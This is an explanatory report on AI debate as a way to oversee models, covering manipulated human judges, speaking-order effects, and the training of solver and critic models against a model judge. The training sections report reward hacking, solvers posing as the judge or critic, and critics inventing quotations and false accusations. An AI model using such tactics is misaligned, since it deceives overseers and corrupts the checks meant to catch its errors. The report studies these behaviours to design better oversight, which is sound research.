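The screening also makes the cause harder to identify. A rewritten speech may happen to be more persuasive than the original, perhaps because it explains a clue better. Repeated rewriting and selection would favour such speeches even if the jargon had no effect. The researchers could have tested this by rewriting some speeches without a manipulation and screening them the same way.

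Every debate also had to pass a quality check, in which a language model scored each side on clarity, organisation, evidence, argument, responsiveness and conduct. Both sides needed at least 27 out of 30. Speeches built around deliberate fallacies passed this check, so a speech can earn high marks for debating skill and still be manipulative.

The opponents could not object to the manipulations. The researchers kept the opponents' speeches unchanged and had written the rebuttals to answer a fixed accusation, however the manipulated side worded it. In a real debate, Bob could say that Alice's forensic vocabulary adds nothing, or that she has attacked a claim he never made. Judges in the experiment had to resist manipulation without an opponent's help, which is probably harder.

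### Noticing and resisting

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any biased argument, which side seemed more biased, and what kind of bias it was. Of the 297 who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported bias, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary one. If half of all debates were manipulated, a report of bias would raise the probability that a debate was manipulated from 50% to only 53%.

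Only 88 people (30%) correctly named the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) also named the type of manipulation. Verbosity was the easiest type to recognise: 21% named it correctly, compared with about 8% for each of the others. A judge can see that one speech is longer, but has to know what a technical term means before calling it needless.

People who named the manipulated side as the more biased one had ruled in its favour less often than everyone else (48% against 63%, p = .014). They may have noticed the manipulation and discounted the argument, or they may have already found the argument weak and called that side biased when the researchers asked. In the same data, 37% of people who ruled against the manipulated side named it as more biased, compared with 24% of those who ruled in its favour. If people simply think worse of the side they rejected, this pattern would appear even if nobody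 noticed the manipulation.

Other results give little reason to think awareness protects judges. People who said they were familiar with the type of manipulation they saw were just as likely to follow it as people who were not. Those who reported noticing any kind of bias chose the manipulated side slightly more often than those who reported none, though this difference could be due to chance. To test whether recognising manipulation helps judges resist it, researchers would need to warn a random half of them before the verdict, and include some false warnings to see whether people started distrusting sound arguments. The Brown researchers asked only after the verdict so that the question would not influence it.

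Resisting the manipulation would not have made the judges more accurate. Participants who named the manipulated side identified the culprit 52% of the time, and the rest did so 51% of the time. Half the manipulated speeches defended the truth, so a judge who discounted them would reject as many right answers as wrong ones. Penalising manipulative presentation would improve accuracy only if dishonest debaters used it more often than honest ones.

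The participants' explanations show that a better way of judging is hard to find. People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but most of them had read the two easier debates. In the necklace debate, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others, because heel marks in the carpet pointed to the thief. In the quarterback debate, they did worse than the others, 63% against 76%. They were also vulnerable to manipulation, choosing the manipulated side in 31 of 45 cases.

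### The advantage of speaking first

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the ordinary debates, at 75% against 32%. A manipulated side also won more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%).

Penalising conduct cannot correct the advantage from speaking order, because the rules decide who speaks first and the debater has done nothing wrong. Deducting points from every first speaker would help only if the size and direction of the advantage stayed the same, and it would hurt honest and dishonest first speakers alike.

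The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers never reversed the order within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so a difference between the stories could look like an effect of order. The study's own data offer some ways to check this:

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Website readers who voted the culprit guilty | Models right about the ordinary debate | Participants right, among those who explained their verdict |
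|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 82% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 58% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 66% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| School trophy | Second | 88% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

The website's readers saw the whole story and voted each suspect guilty or innocent. They did not find the culprits harder to identify in the two stories where the accuser spoke second, and neither did the models that read the ordinary debates. This makes an effect of order more plausible. However, the participants saw only the evidence that the debaters selected, and the briefcase debate may have made the innocent porter look guilty. Four stories are too few to rule that out. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the same debates in both orders, because neither side's speeches depended on the other's exact wording.

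Experiments with model judges have found an advantage for the second speaker instead. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of language models argue about moral and other subjective questions before Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the models took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker, who had the last word and an extra chance to reply, in five of the six pairings. *When Order Matters* (2026) had several models discuss a question in sequence and decide by majority, and found that a strong model had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

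Speaking order doesn't always favour the same position, so removing the advantage is safer than compensating for it. Debaters can write each round at the same time, as in the 2019 OpenAI rules, without seeing each other's latest argument. Different judges can then read the same debate in opposite orders. Carro and colleagues point out that this swap doesn't work when debaters take turns, because the second speaker would be replying to something the judge hadn't yet read.

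### Debates that helped people

A second study of human judges from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), was more encouraging. It tested people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while questioning a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

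This design reduced the risk of an unfair presentation. Both debaters wrote at the same time, had at most 100 words per turn, and appeared in both orders across the debates. These limits may have helped, but the study did not compare debates with and without them. The debaters were also not told to use jargon or fallacies, so the improvement does not contradict the Brown result. Debate can help people on average even if a debater who exploits their habits can still mislead them.

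The two studies also differ on whether confident judges are more often right. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people judging individually were right 61.3% of the time, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. In the Brown study, the most confident participants were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to choose a manipulated side. The topics and debaters were too different for a direct comparison, but a developer should not assume that a confident judge hasn't been manipulated.

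An early impression can also come from outside the debate. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with access to GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. Some read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which improved their accuracy when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

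A judge who knows which answer the model favours starts with an impression that neither debater caused, so there is nobody to penalise for it. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as one who starts neutral and does not know which side the model favours. Developers can hide the model's preference when they assign the sides, but not when people are checking an answer they have already seen.

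### Who would pay for a presentation penalty

A rule that rewards polish could favour the less sincere debater. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5-chat to compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. Yet models won more debates when they argued for what they believed, so deducting points for unclear writing might have hurt sincere debaters more often. The questions were subjective, so the result is not direct evidence about debates with right and wrong answers.

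A penalty for length could likewise fall mainly on Bob, because his explanation of the hospital figures takes more words than Alice's totals. An equal word limit would stop Alice from winning by writing more, but it too could fall mainly on Bob.

The judge could instead let debaters challenge each other's presentation. If Alice writes about a "favourable aggregate mortality profile", Bob can propose replacing it with "38 of 1,000 patients died" and ask what that leaves out. If Alice names an omission that matters, her wording was precise and stays. Otherwise the judge reads Bob's version, and Alice loses only the impression of expertise. If Bob writes "risk-adjusted mortality" and Alice proposes "death rate", he can keep his term by answering that hers ignores how ill the patients were.

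The same challenge would work for padding, with a shorter passage as the proposed replacement. The judge would compare two pieces of text, which is easier than deciding whether a debater meant to impress. But a dishonest opponent could waste an honest debater's space with a series of bad summaries, so each debater should have only a few challenges.

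## What debaters learn when they are trained against a judge

The Brown researchers told their debaters to use jargon and repetition. Training can produce such tactics without instructions, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever won votes, including moves that nobody thought to forbid.

Early debate training used the hidden QuALITY stories, and researchers made each debater defend the wrong answer half the time. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training the judge too, in the hope that it would learn which norms of debate led to accurate verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a version of direct preference optimisation adapted to debates with several turns. This method trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely.

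Those debaters could not choose their side, so training could make them more persuasive but not teach them to give better answers. To test whether debate improves answers, researchers have to let debaters give their own answers.

### A solver and a critic sharing one model

Kenton and colleagues published their experiment with a solver and a critic in August 2026. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not update during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

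The solver earned r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic earned 1 − r. Both were subject to the deduction for exceeding the word limit, and a malformed response scored −1. Both players reasoned in private before writing.

For comparison, the researchers trained a solver without a critic against the same judge, and another directly on the true answers.

| Training | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
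|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, scored by the judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, scored by the judge | 4 | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, scored against true answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the 4.67 points between the first and last rows, and debate gained 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the top figure comes from one run. If that run had peaked a point higher, the share would have been 37%. The researchers also estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reached a higher peak than the solver alone, but they concede that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

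They attach more importance to what happened after the peak. The solver without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and because only half of each batch trained the solver. They also played each side against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both sides seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same tactics.

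### How the researchers measured the judge

A judge who accepts nearly everything will look accurate if most solutions are right. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. It counts right solutions accepted (TP), wrong solutions rejected (TN), wrong solutions accepted (FP) and right solutions rejected (FN):

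(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A credulous judge accepts 74 of the right ones, but also 23 of the 25 wrong ones. A more careful judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Both judges give 76 correct verdicts, but the credulous judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.17 and the careful one has 0.41.

Kenton and colleagues counted a falling coefficient as reward hacking. It fell steadily without a critic but held up much longer with one. It would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions, so a fall can indicate manipulation by either player.

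Tricks that work on the judge seem to carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, reward hacking began sooner. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, whereas a technique for solving one problem may be useless for another.

### Learned conduct

The researchers also ran the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason step by step and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. In some of these debates, the solver could reply to the critic.

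| Judge | Speakers | What the solver learned | What the critic learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Solver | Posing as the judge or the critic, sounding authoritative, declaring problems flawed | |
| Standard | Solver, critic | Taking shortcuts, occasionally declaring problems flawed | Pointing out skipped steps, quibbling over the problem's wording |
| Weakened | Solver | Much the same as with the standard judge, especially posing as others | |
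| Weakened | Solver, critic | Much the same as with the standard judge and a critic | Inventing quotations, falsely saying that the solver had misread the problem, bold text and capitals |
| Weakened | Solver, critic, solver | The same, then bold text, capitals and accusations in the reply | The same |

These descriptions come from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and the researchers give a rate for only one behaviour. Without a critic, the solver posed as another party in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. During the same training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

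In one published example, the solver was given a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile, to which the boss adds nine letters in order during the day. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the remaining letters be typed? The solver answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still on the pile, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. The correct answer is 704, since letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive after some of the others have been typed. After its working, the solver added invented remarks in which a critic found no flaw and the judge approved, although the debate had no critic. The real judge accepted the answer.

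The judge already had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but adding a critic that gained whenever the solver lost a vote did more to stop the impersonation. Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why.

Impersonation is still an obvious move to penalise, since an honest solver never needs to write the judge's lines. But late in that training, nearly every solution contained the trick, so penalising it then would not have helped anyone identify the wrong answers. A penalty would have been useful earlier, to deter solvers from using the trick.

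Quibbling is harder to penalise. One kind of quibble, that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex, is sometimes a fair objection. Quibbles rarely won a majority of the standard judge's votes, but they sometimes won one or two, and the critic was rewarded for each vote. If only the majority verdict had counted, most quibbles would have received no reward, but neither would a sound objection that won three votes out of eight.

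False accusations can look just like true ones. In one debate, the solver found the minimum of an expression by using a value that no allowed numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. In another, the solver correctly found that x was 64 or 1/4, but the critic falsely claimed that the solver had contradicted itself about when a formula applied. Both critiques declared the solution wrong and blamed a single decisive error. A judge could tell them apart only by working through the algebra, as the standard judge did in both cases.

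The weakened judge was less able to do this, and it benefited from hearing the solver's reply. Its coefficient held up best when the solver could reply, less well with a critic alone, and worst with no critic. With a reply, the solver's accuracy nearly matched the level it reached under the standard judge. In preliminary tests, the standard judge gained nothing from a reply. The weakened judge's verdicts improved even though the solver used its reply to shout back.

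### A rule that cost nothing to break

The critic's default instructions were to put the truth first, confirm correct solutions, raise only errors that changed the answer, and treat misleading the judge as a failure. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Critics instructed instead to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

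The scoring explains this. Suppose a solution is right, and the solver will get all eight votes if the critic confirms it. Confirming earns the critic 0. A quibble earns 0.125 if it wins one vote and 0 if it wins none, so attacking never scores worse than confirming. A conduct rule that appears only in the debater's instructions is not a penalty, because breaking it does not lower the debater's score.

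Training also overrode bad instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give convincing wrong answers. These solvers began with low accuracy, and one wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to be wrong. By the end, they no longer followed the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and they reached about the same peak accuracy as solvers with ordinary instructions.

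A critic told to deceive the weakened judge invented arithmetic errors, which the judge accepted, and training did not stop it from doing so. Together, these tests suggest that debaters keep following an instruction when it wins votes and drop it when it loses them, whether or not the instruction is honest. The researchers call this a mild test, because deception learned during earlier training might be harder to remove than deception prompted by an instruction.

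### What word limits and format charges did

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues blame the judge's preference for long answers. When the critic wins almost every time, the solver earns almost nothing whether its answer is right or wrong, so it has little reason to prefer right answers. The researchers think debaters will manipulate the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

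A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

The limit applies equally to true and false critiques, but in practice it probably still passes the test of falling more heavily on dishonest debaters. A critic who has found a real error can often state it in a few sentences, while one who has found nothing can no longer overwhelm the judge with a long list. The honest critic's advantage disappears when the real error is subtle, and Kenton and colleagues regard the loss of explanations as the main drawback of their limits.

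Their results do not show how large that loss was. Training went much the same way and reached similar peak accuracy under limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. But many errors in competition mathematics come down to one bad step, whereas a flaw in the design of a medical trial might take a page to explain.

Stricter format penalties did not help. The researchers hoped short numbered steps would be easier to check, so they required a lone solver to write them and penalised it for breaking the format. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the requirement. The researchers suspect the solver put effort into the format that it needed for the mathematics.

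### Critics who were free to agree

Critics do not always attack right answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critics who had no training in debate and could either agree or disagree with a proposed answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples. The study compared debate with an adviser who chose an answer and defended it unopposed. It scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

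| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |

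The first figure drops to 7.3 points when the judge is given a simpler prompt. The original prompt urged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject too many correct answers when it heard only one side.

In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A penalty should have this effect. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than inventing faults in right ones. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained did the opposite by the end of training.

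In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked answers less when they had a critic. Among its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A judge that only repeats the critic's opinion cannot catch a false accusation. With only five pairs of models, these explanations are still hypotheses.

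Speeches after the critic's first made almost no difference, whereas the solver's reply had helped the weakened judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. A likely reason is that untrained critics seldom made false accusations, so a reply had little to correct.

### Choosing the harshest critique

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to predict the effects of training. In a 2026 experiment, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, acting as the judge, then estimated the probability that each solution was right. Choosing the solution with the highest rating from several imitates a solver trained to win, and choosing the critique that lowered the rating most imitates a trained critic. This took about 52,500 pieces of writing per problem and cost about $500.

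The experiment covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. On programming questions with no critic, choosing solutions the judge preferred raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques rather than a random one made no significant difference overall. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large benefit. Averaging may be a gentler way to deal with false accusations than penalising them. The judge scores the solution separately after each critique, so a persuasive falsehood in one critique distorts only one score.

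The result seems to conflict with preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which the solver did no better with critics that did not learn alongside it than with no critic. But the two experiments put very different amounts of pressure on the solver. Over a long training run, a solver can learn the blind spots of a critic that never changes, whereas picking the best of 20 existing solutions cannot teach it anything new.

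The critics also started from different places.

| Experiment | Critic's instructions | How the critic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Confirm right solutions, or in one run argue against every solution | Learned from the judge's votes | Almost stopped conceding, but the solver improved |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Agree or disagree | Did not change | Judges accepted fewer wrong answers in three pairs of five |
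| Arcadia Alignment | Attack and never concede | Researchers picked the most damaging of ten critiques | A critic usually helped, but a harsher one added little |

Arcadia Alignment's critics were already as hostile as their instructions could make them, so selection had less left to add.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar training experiment with a Qwen model, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. They note that the model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and think this is why the experimenters limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. When the solver is nearly always right, the critic has few real errors to find, so inventing them is the main way to win. Kenton and colleagues had also seen critics dominate when their critiques had no length limit.

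A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. Rejecting 80% of correct solutions would be unacceptable if people relied on the individual verdicts, but it might do little harm to training.

### Should a false accusation cost the critic?

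If a solver is right 74.7% of the time and the critic always says it is wrong, about three in four accusations are false. Kenton and colleagues' critics were close to this by the end of training. The only penalty for a false accusation was failing to win votes, and conceding would not have won those votes either.

A charge for false accusations would change this, but it would also discourage honest suspicion. Suppose the judge accepts any solution that the critic does not attack. An attack wins 80% of the votes if the error is real and 10% if it is not. Without a charge, even a critic who is sure that the solution is right gains 0.1 by attacking. If each false accusation costs c, attacking is worthwhile only when the critic's probability of a real error is above:

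(c − 0.1) / (c + 0.7)

| Charge for a false accusation | Lowest probability of error at which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 53% |

At a penalty of 0.5, an honest critic who sees a 30% chance of a serious error will say nothing. If the critic is well calibrated, three in ten of those solutions are wrong, and the judge will accept the wrong ones along with the rest. A small penalty, just above the reward for a false accusation, removes the incentive to attack solutions the critic knows are right, while still letting honest critics raise most of their doubts.

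Somebody also has to decide which accusations are false. If the judge decides, the penalty misses every false accusation that the judge believes, and those are the harmful ones. It may also fall on true accusations that the judge cannot follow. The weakened judge, which critics swayed easily, could end up penalising honest critics more than dishonest ones.

A correct accusation can still contain a false statement. One of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems asked how long a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The solver had guessed a formula from a single example. The critic tested it on a star with two arms, each one step long. The formula gave 6, and the critic convinced the judge that the solution was wrong by claiming that the true answer was 4. The true answer is 5, which also proves the solution wrong. The walker makes three visits to the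 tips on average, and each takes a step out and a step back, except the last, which needs only the step out.

A rule that punishes any false claim by the critic would penalise this critic even though it exposed a real error. A rule that looks only at whether the solution was wrong would let a critic invent errors in any solution it suspected was wrong. A fairer rule would let the critic correct the 4 to a 5 without penalty, because its objection still holds after the correction, while the false accusation about x would not.

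Judges sometimes punish false accusations even when no rule tells them to. Arcadia Alignment's critics could not reason privately, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before reaching a real one. By then, the researchers say, the judge was very suspicious of the critic. The earlier false alarms therefore counted against a critic that had found a real flaw. Letting critics think before they write would prevent some of these losses.

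### Accusations that are true and still misleading

A critic penalised for false accusations could switch to insinuation. In one debate before the weakened judge, the solver calculated a derivative correctly, and the critic asked the judge to look carefully at the calculation without saying that anything was wrong. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a vague bluff, but it contains no false statement to penalise. One group of their critics were even instructed to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking if they could find no error. An honest critic with a real but unproven suspicion would write much the same thing. The solver responded by explaining its calculation, and the judge ruled correctly.

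An ambiguous question can also let a critic make an objection that is true but unfair. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found 552 cases of ambiguous instructions in 1,140 programming tasks from a widely used test set. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the automatic test required nine. A critic could correctly predict that a program returning ten dates would fail. The study calls such openings "free wins" for critics and dealt with them by repairing the questions. Penalising the critic would have punished an accurate prediction.

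### The nearest experiments

None of these experiments penalised a critic specifically for false accusations. Kenton and colleagues came closest when they used the true answers to reward critics. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, testing two rewards. The first rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. The second rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, so a persuasive false accusation now lost reward.

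The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. They did not study what either critic wrote, so it is unknown whether false accusations became rarer, or whether the second critic also held back honest ones.

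They also tried allowing draws in preliminary debates, which might have let a critic with nothing to say avoid attacking the solution. The solver did no better than without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The published account does not include how the draws were scored, so the test is weak evidence about other ways of rewarding a critic for admitting that a solution is right.

Developers can base rewards on true answers only for problems whose answers are known, and they want debate mainly for problems whose answers aren't. They could train a critic on solved problems and hope that it stays honest on unsolved ones, but Kenton and colleagues did not test this. A program can catch some false accusations without knowing the right answer. When a critic claims to quote the solution, the program can search the solution for those words and penalise the critic if they are missing. This would have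 caught the quotations that critics invented for the weakened judge, and it would rarely penalise an honest critic who can copy accurately.

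## Turning the criteria into a judging procedure

Software can penalise an invented quotation because the developers have specified what to search for, where to search and what penalty to apply if there is no match. An instruction such as "do not mislead the judge" includes no such details, so two judges could apply it to the same speech and reach different results.

### What a criterion has to specify

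A usable criterion specifies the defect, the evidence that establishes it, who may raise it, how the accused debater may reply, and the penalty. The table gives example criteria for the hospital debate, where Alice argues that hospital A is safer and Bob correctly argues for B. Each speech is limited to 50 words.

| Defect | Evidence | Who raises it | Reply allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the source | Software | Replace them with the exact words | 2 points, or nothing once corrected |
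| Unanswered question | The question bears on the verdict, and the next speech neither answers it nor explains why not | The debater who asked | Answer in the following speech | 1 point |
| Overlong speech | A word count | Software | None | 0.05 points per extra word |
| False accusation | A verified quotation contradicts it | The accused debater | Withdraw it | 1 point, or nothing once withdrawn |

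The right to reply helps honest debaters most, because a debater who miscopied a sentence can correct it, but one who invented a sentence has no original to replace it with.

Kenton and colleagues gave their judges a less complete criterion. A solution had to prove any advanced theorem it used, but the judges could decide what counted as advanced. The ordinary solver's instructions did not mention this rule, so an honest solver could lose for using a theorem without proving it. In debates without a rebuttal, it also had no chance to argue that the theorem was standard.

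Debaters and judges also need the same criteria. The debaters in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* read that judges would discount a reply to an early argument if it came only in the final speech. The judges' instructions included no such discount, so a debater who believed the warning might have left out a useful reply.

### Who applies it

Software applies the same rules to both debaters, and neither can argue its way out of a penalty. It is suited to checking for defects of form, such as excess length and inexact quotation.

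An opponent is better placed than the judge to notice a misleading omission and challenge it. Developers can discourage baseless challenges by penalising those that fail. Suppose a successful challenge gains 1 point and a failed one loses 2. A challenge is then worth making only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of success.

Current models may misjudge the chance that a challenge will succeed. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, models privately estimated their chance of winning after each speech. Across 60 debates between different models, the average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although it should have been 50% because only one side can win. Some models debated copies of themselves and knew their chance was 50%, yet their average estimate rose from 50% to 57.1%. A debater who put a challenge's chance of success at 83% when it was 50% would lose an average of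 half a point per challenge. Asking models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 percentage points. The models estimated their chances in whole debates rather than single challenges. Nobody had trained them on the results, so charges might work better on trained debaters.

The judge can assess defects that depend on the whole exchange, such as a failure to answer a question. But manipulative presentation is meant to influence the judge, whether a person or a model, and people seldom notice it. A judge who does notice it still has to disregard something they have already read.

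### Screening and the rules of evidence

A screener avoids this problem by removing the move before the judge sees it. American courts have a similar arrangement. In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jurors may hear, and the jurors decide the facts, so the judge of an AI debate corresponds to the jury. Relevant evidence is normally admissible, but Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows the court to exclude it if its value as proof is "substantially outweighed" by dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury, wasting time and needless repetition. These dangers resemble the manipulation, stalling and padding in AI debates.

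The word "substantially" makes admission the default. A similar default would suit AI debate, because the judge cannot correct for a sound argument that a screener has wrongly removed. A screener could remove Alice's description of a grieving family at hospital B, since it proves almost nothing about the hospital's safety and may sway the judge a great deal. But if Bob points out that Alice misquoted the audit, that should stay, because it bears on whether to trust her summary.

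The comparison has limits. A trial judge can usually understand how evidence relates to the case, and can hear both lawyers before excluding it. A screener in an AI debate might have to decide how much a technical argument proves, which is the kind of question that made the debate necessary. Some rules of evidence also serve purposes other than finding the truth. The privilege for conversations between lawyers and clients, for example, protects their relationship even when the conversations would help establish the facts.

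Screening is therefore safest for moves with no value as proof, such as lines that pretend to come from the judge. The screener should leave a note where it has removed something and let the debater reuse the space. Otherwise, a judge who cannot see Bob's answer may penalise him for not giving one.

### Judging the arguments or judging the answer

Two published sets of instructions for model judges require different kinds of verdict. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, the judge had to decide which side had argued better. After working through each disagreement, the judge ranked both sides' main arguments by importance and checked whether each was clearly and logically linked to its evidence. The judge then looked for contradictions and for arguments that the other side had left unanswered. The judge could not add its own arguments or credit the same argument twice, and had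 to comment on all six speeches.

The judge used by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, ruled only on the solver's final answer, except when applying the rule about unproved theorems. It had to examine the critique sceptically, since the critic might attack a correct solution. The solver's instructions, however, described both its reasoning and its final answer as critical to the decision.

A judge can score the arguments even when nobody knows the right answer, as with the policy motions in the 60 debates. Scoring also breaks one large decision into smaller ones and leaves reasons that somebody else can check. But an honest debater can lose by forgetting to answer a point or explaining a sound argument badly.

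Judging only the answer gives developers the information they want from the debate, and they can test the judge on questions with known answers. A clumsy honest debater loses only if the clumsiness misleads the judge. But the judge may still have to solve the problem after finding a flaw in the reasoning. A debater is also not penalised for a dishonest tactic that the judge recognises.

Asking a judge which performance is better may encourage reward hacking. In a preliminary experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose one. Reward hacking developed faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment had no critic and no detailed scoring criteria, so it is only indirect evidence about scoring arguments in a debate.

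The judge could also decide on the answer, using defects as evidence about which debater to trust. To do that, the judge needs to know how often each defect appears in the arguments of honest and dishonest debaters.

### How much a flag should count

Suppose researchers assign the roles in a large number of debates and check every performance for one defect. They flag it in 60% of dishonest performances and 20% of honest ones. If a judge thinks a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest and then sees a flag, the chance that the debater is dishonest becomes:

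0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

A flag is useful evidence here, but if it meant an automatic loss, one in five honest debaters would lose because of it. The judge would also have to ignore everything else they knew. If Bob's arguments had already made the judge 90% sure that he was honest, a flag would lower that to 75%, and Bob should still win.

Checking both debaters is more informative than checking one. If the flags are independent, then in 48% of debates only the dishonest debater will have a flag, and in 8% only the honest debater will. So when exactly one debater has a flag, that debater is the dishonest one about 86% of the time. In the other 44% of debates, both debaters or neither will have a flag, so the flags do not help the judge choose.

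The flag becomes less informative as the two rates converge. In this table, the rate for dishonest debaters stays at 60%:

| Honest debaters flagged, and defeated by automatic loss | Chance that a flagged debater is dishonest | The same chance if the opponent has no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 86% |
| 40% | 60% | 69% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 46% | 39% |

If honest and dishonest debaters both commit a defect 60% of the time, flagging it doesn't help the judge tell them apart, and penalising it with an automatic loss would make 60% of honest debaters lose. If honest debaters commit the defect more often, as they might with long explanations, a flag is evidence of honesty.

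Detecting small differences takes many debates. Researchers would need nearly 400 performances from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 50%. They would also have to repeat the measurement after training, because debaters change their behaviour to avoid penalties.

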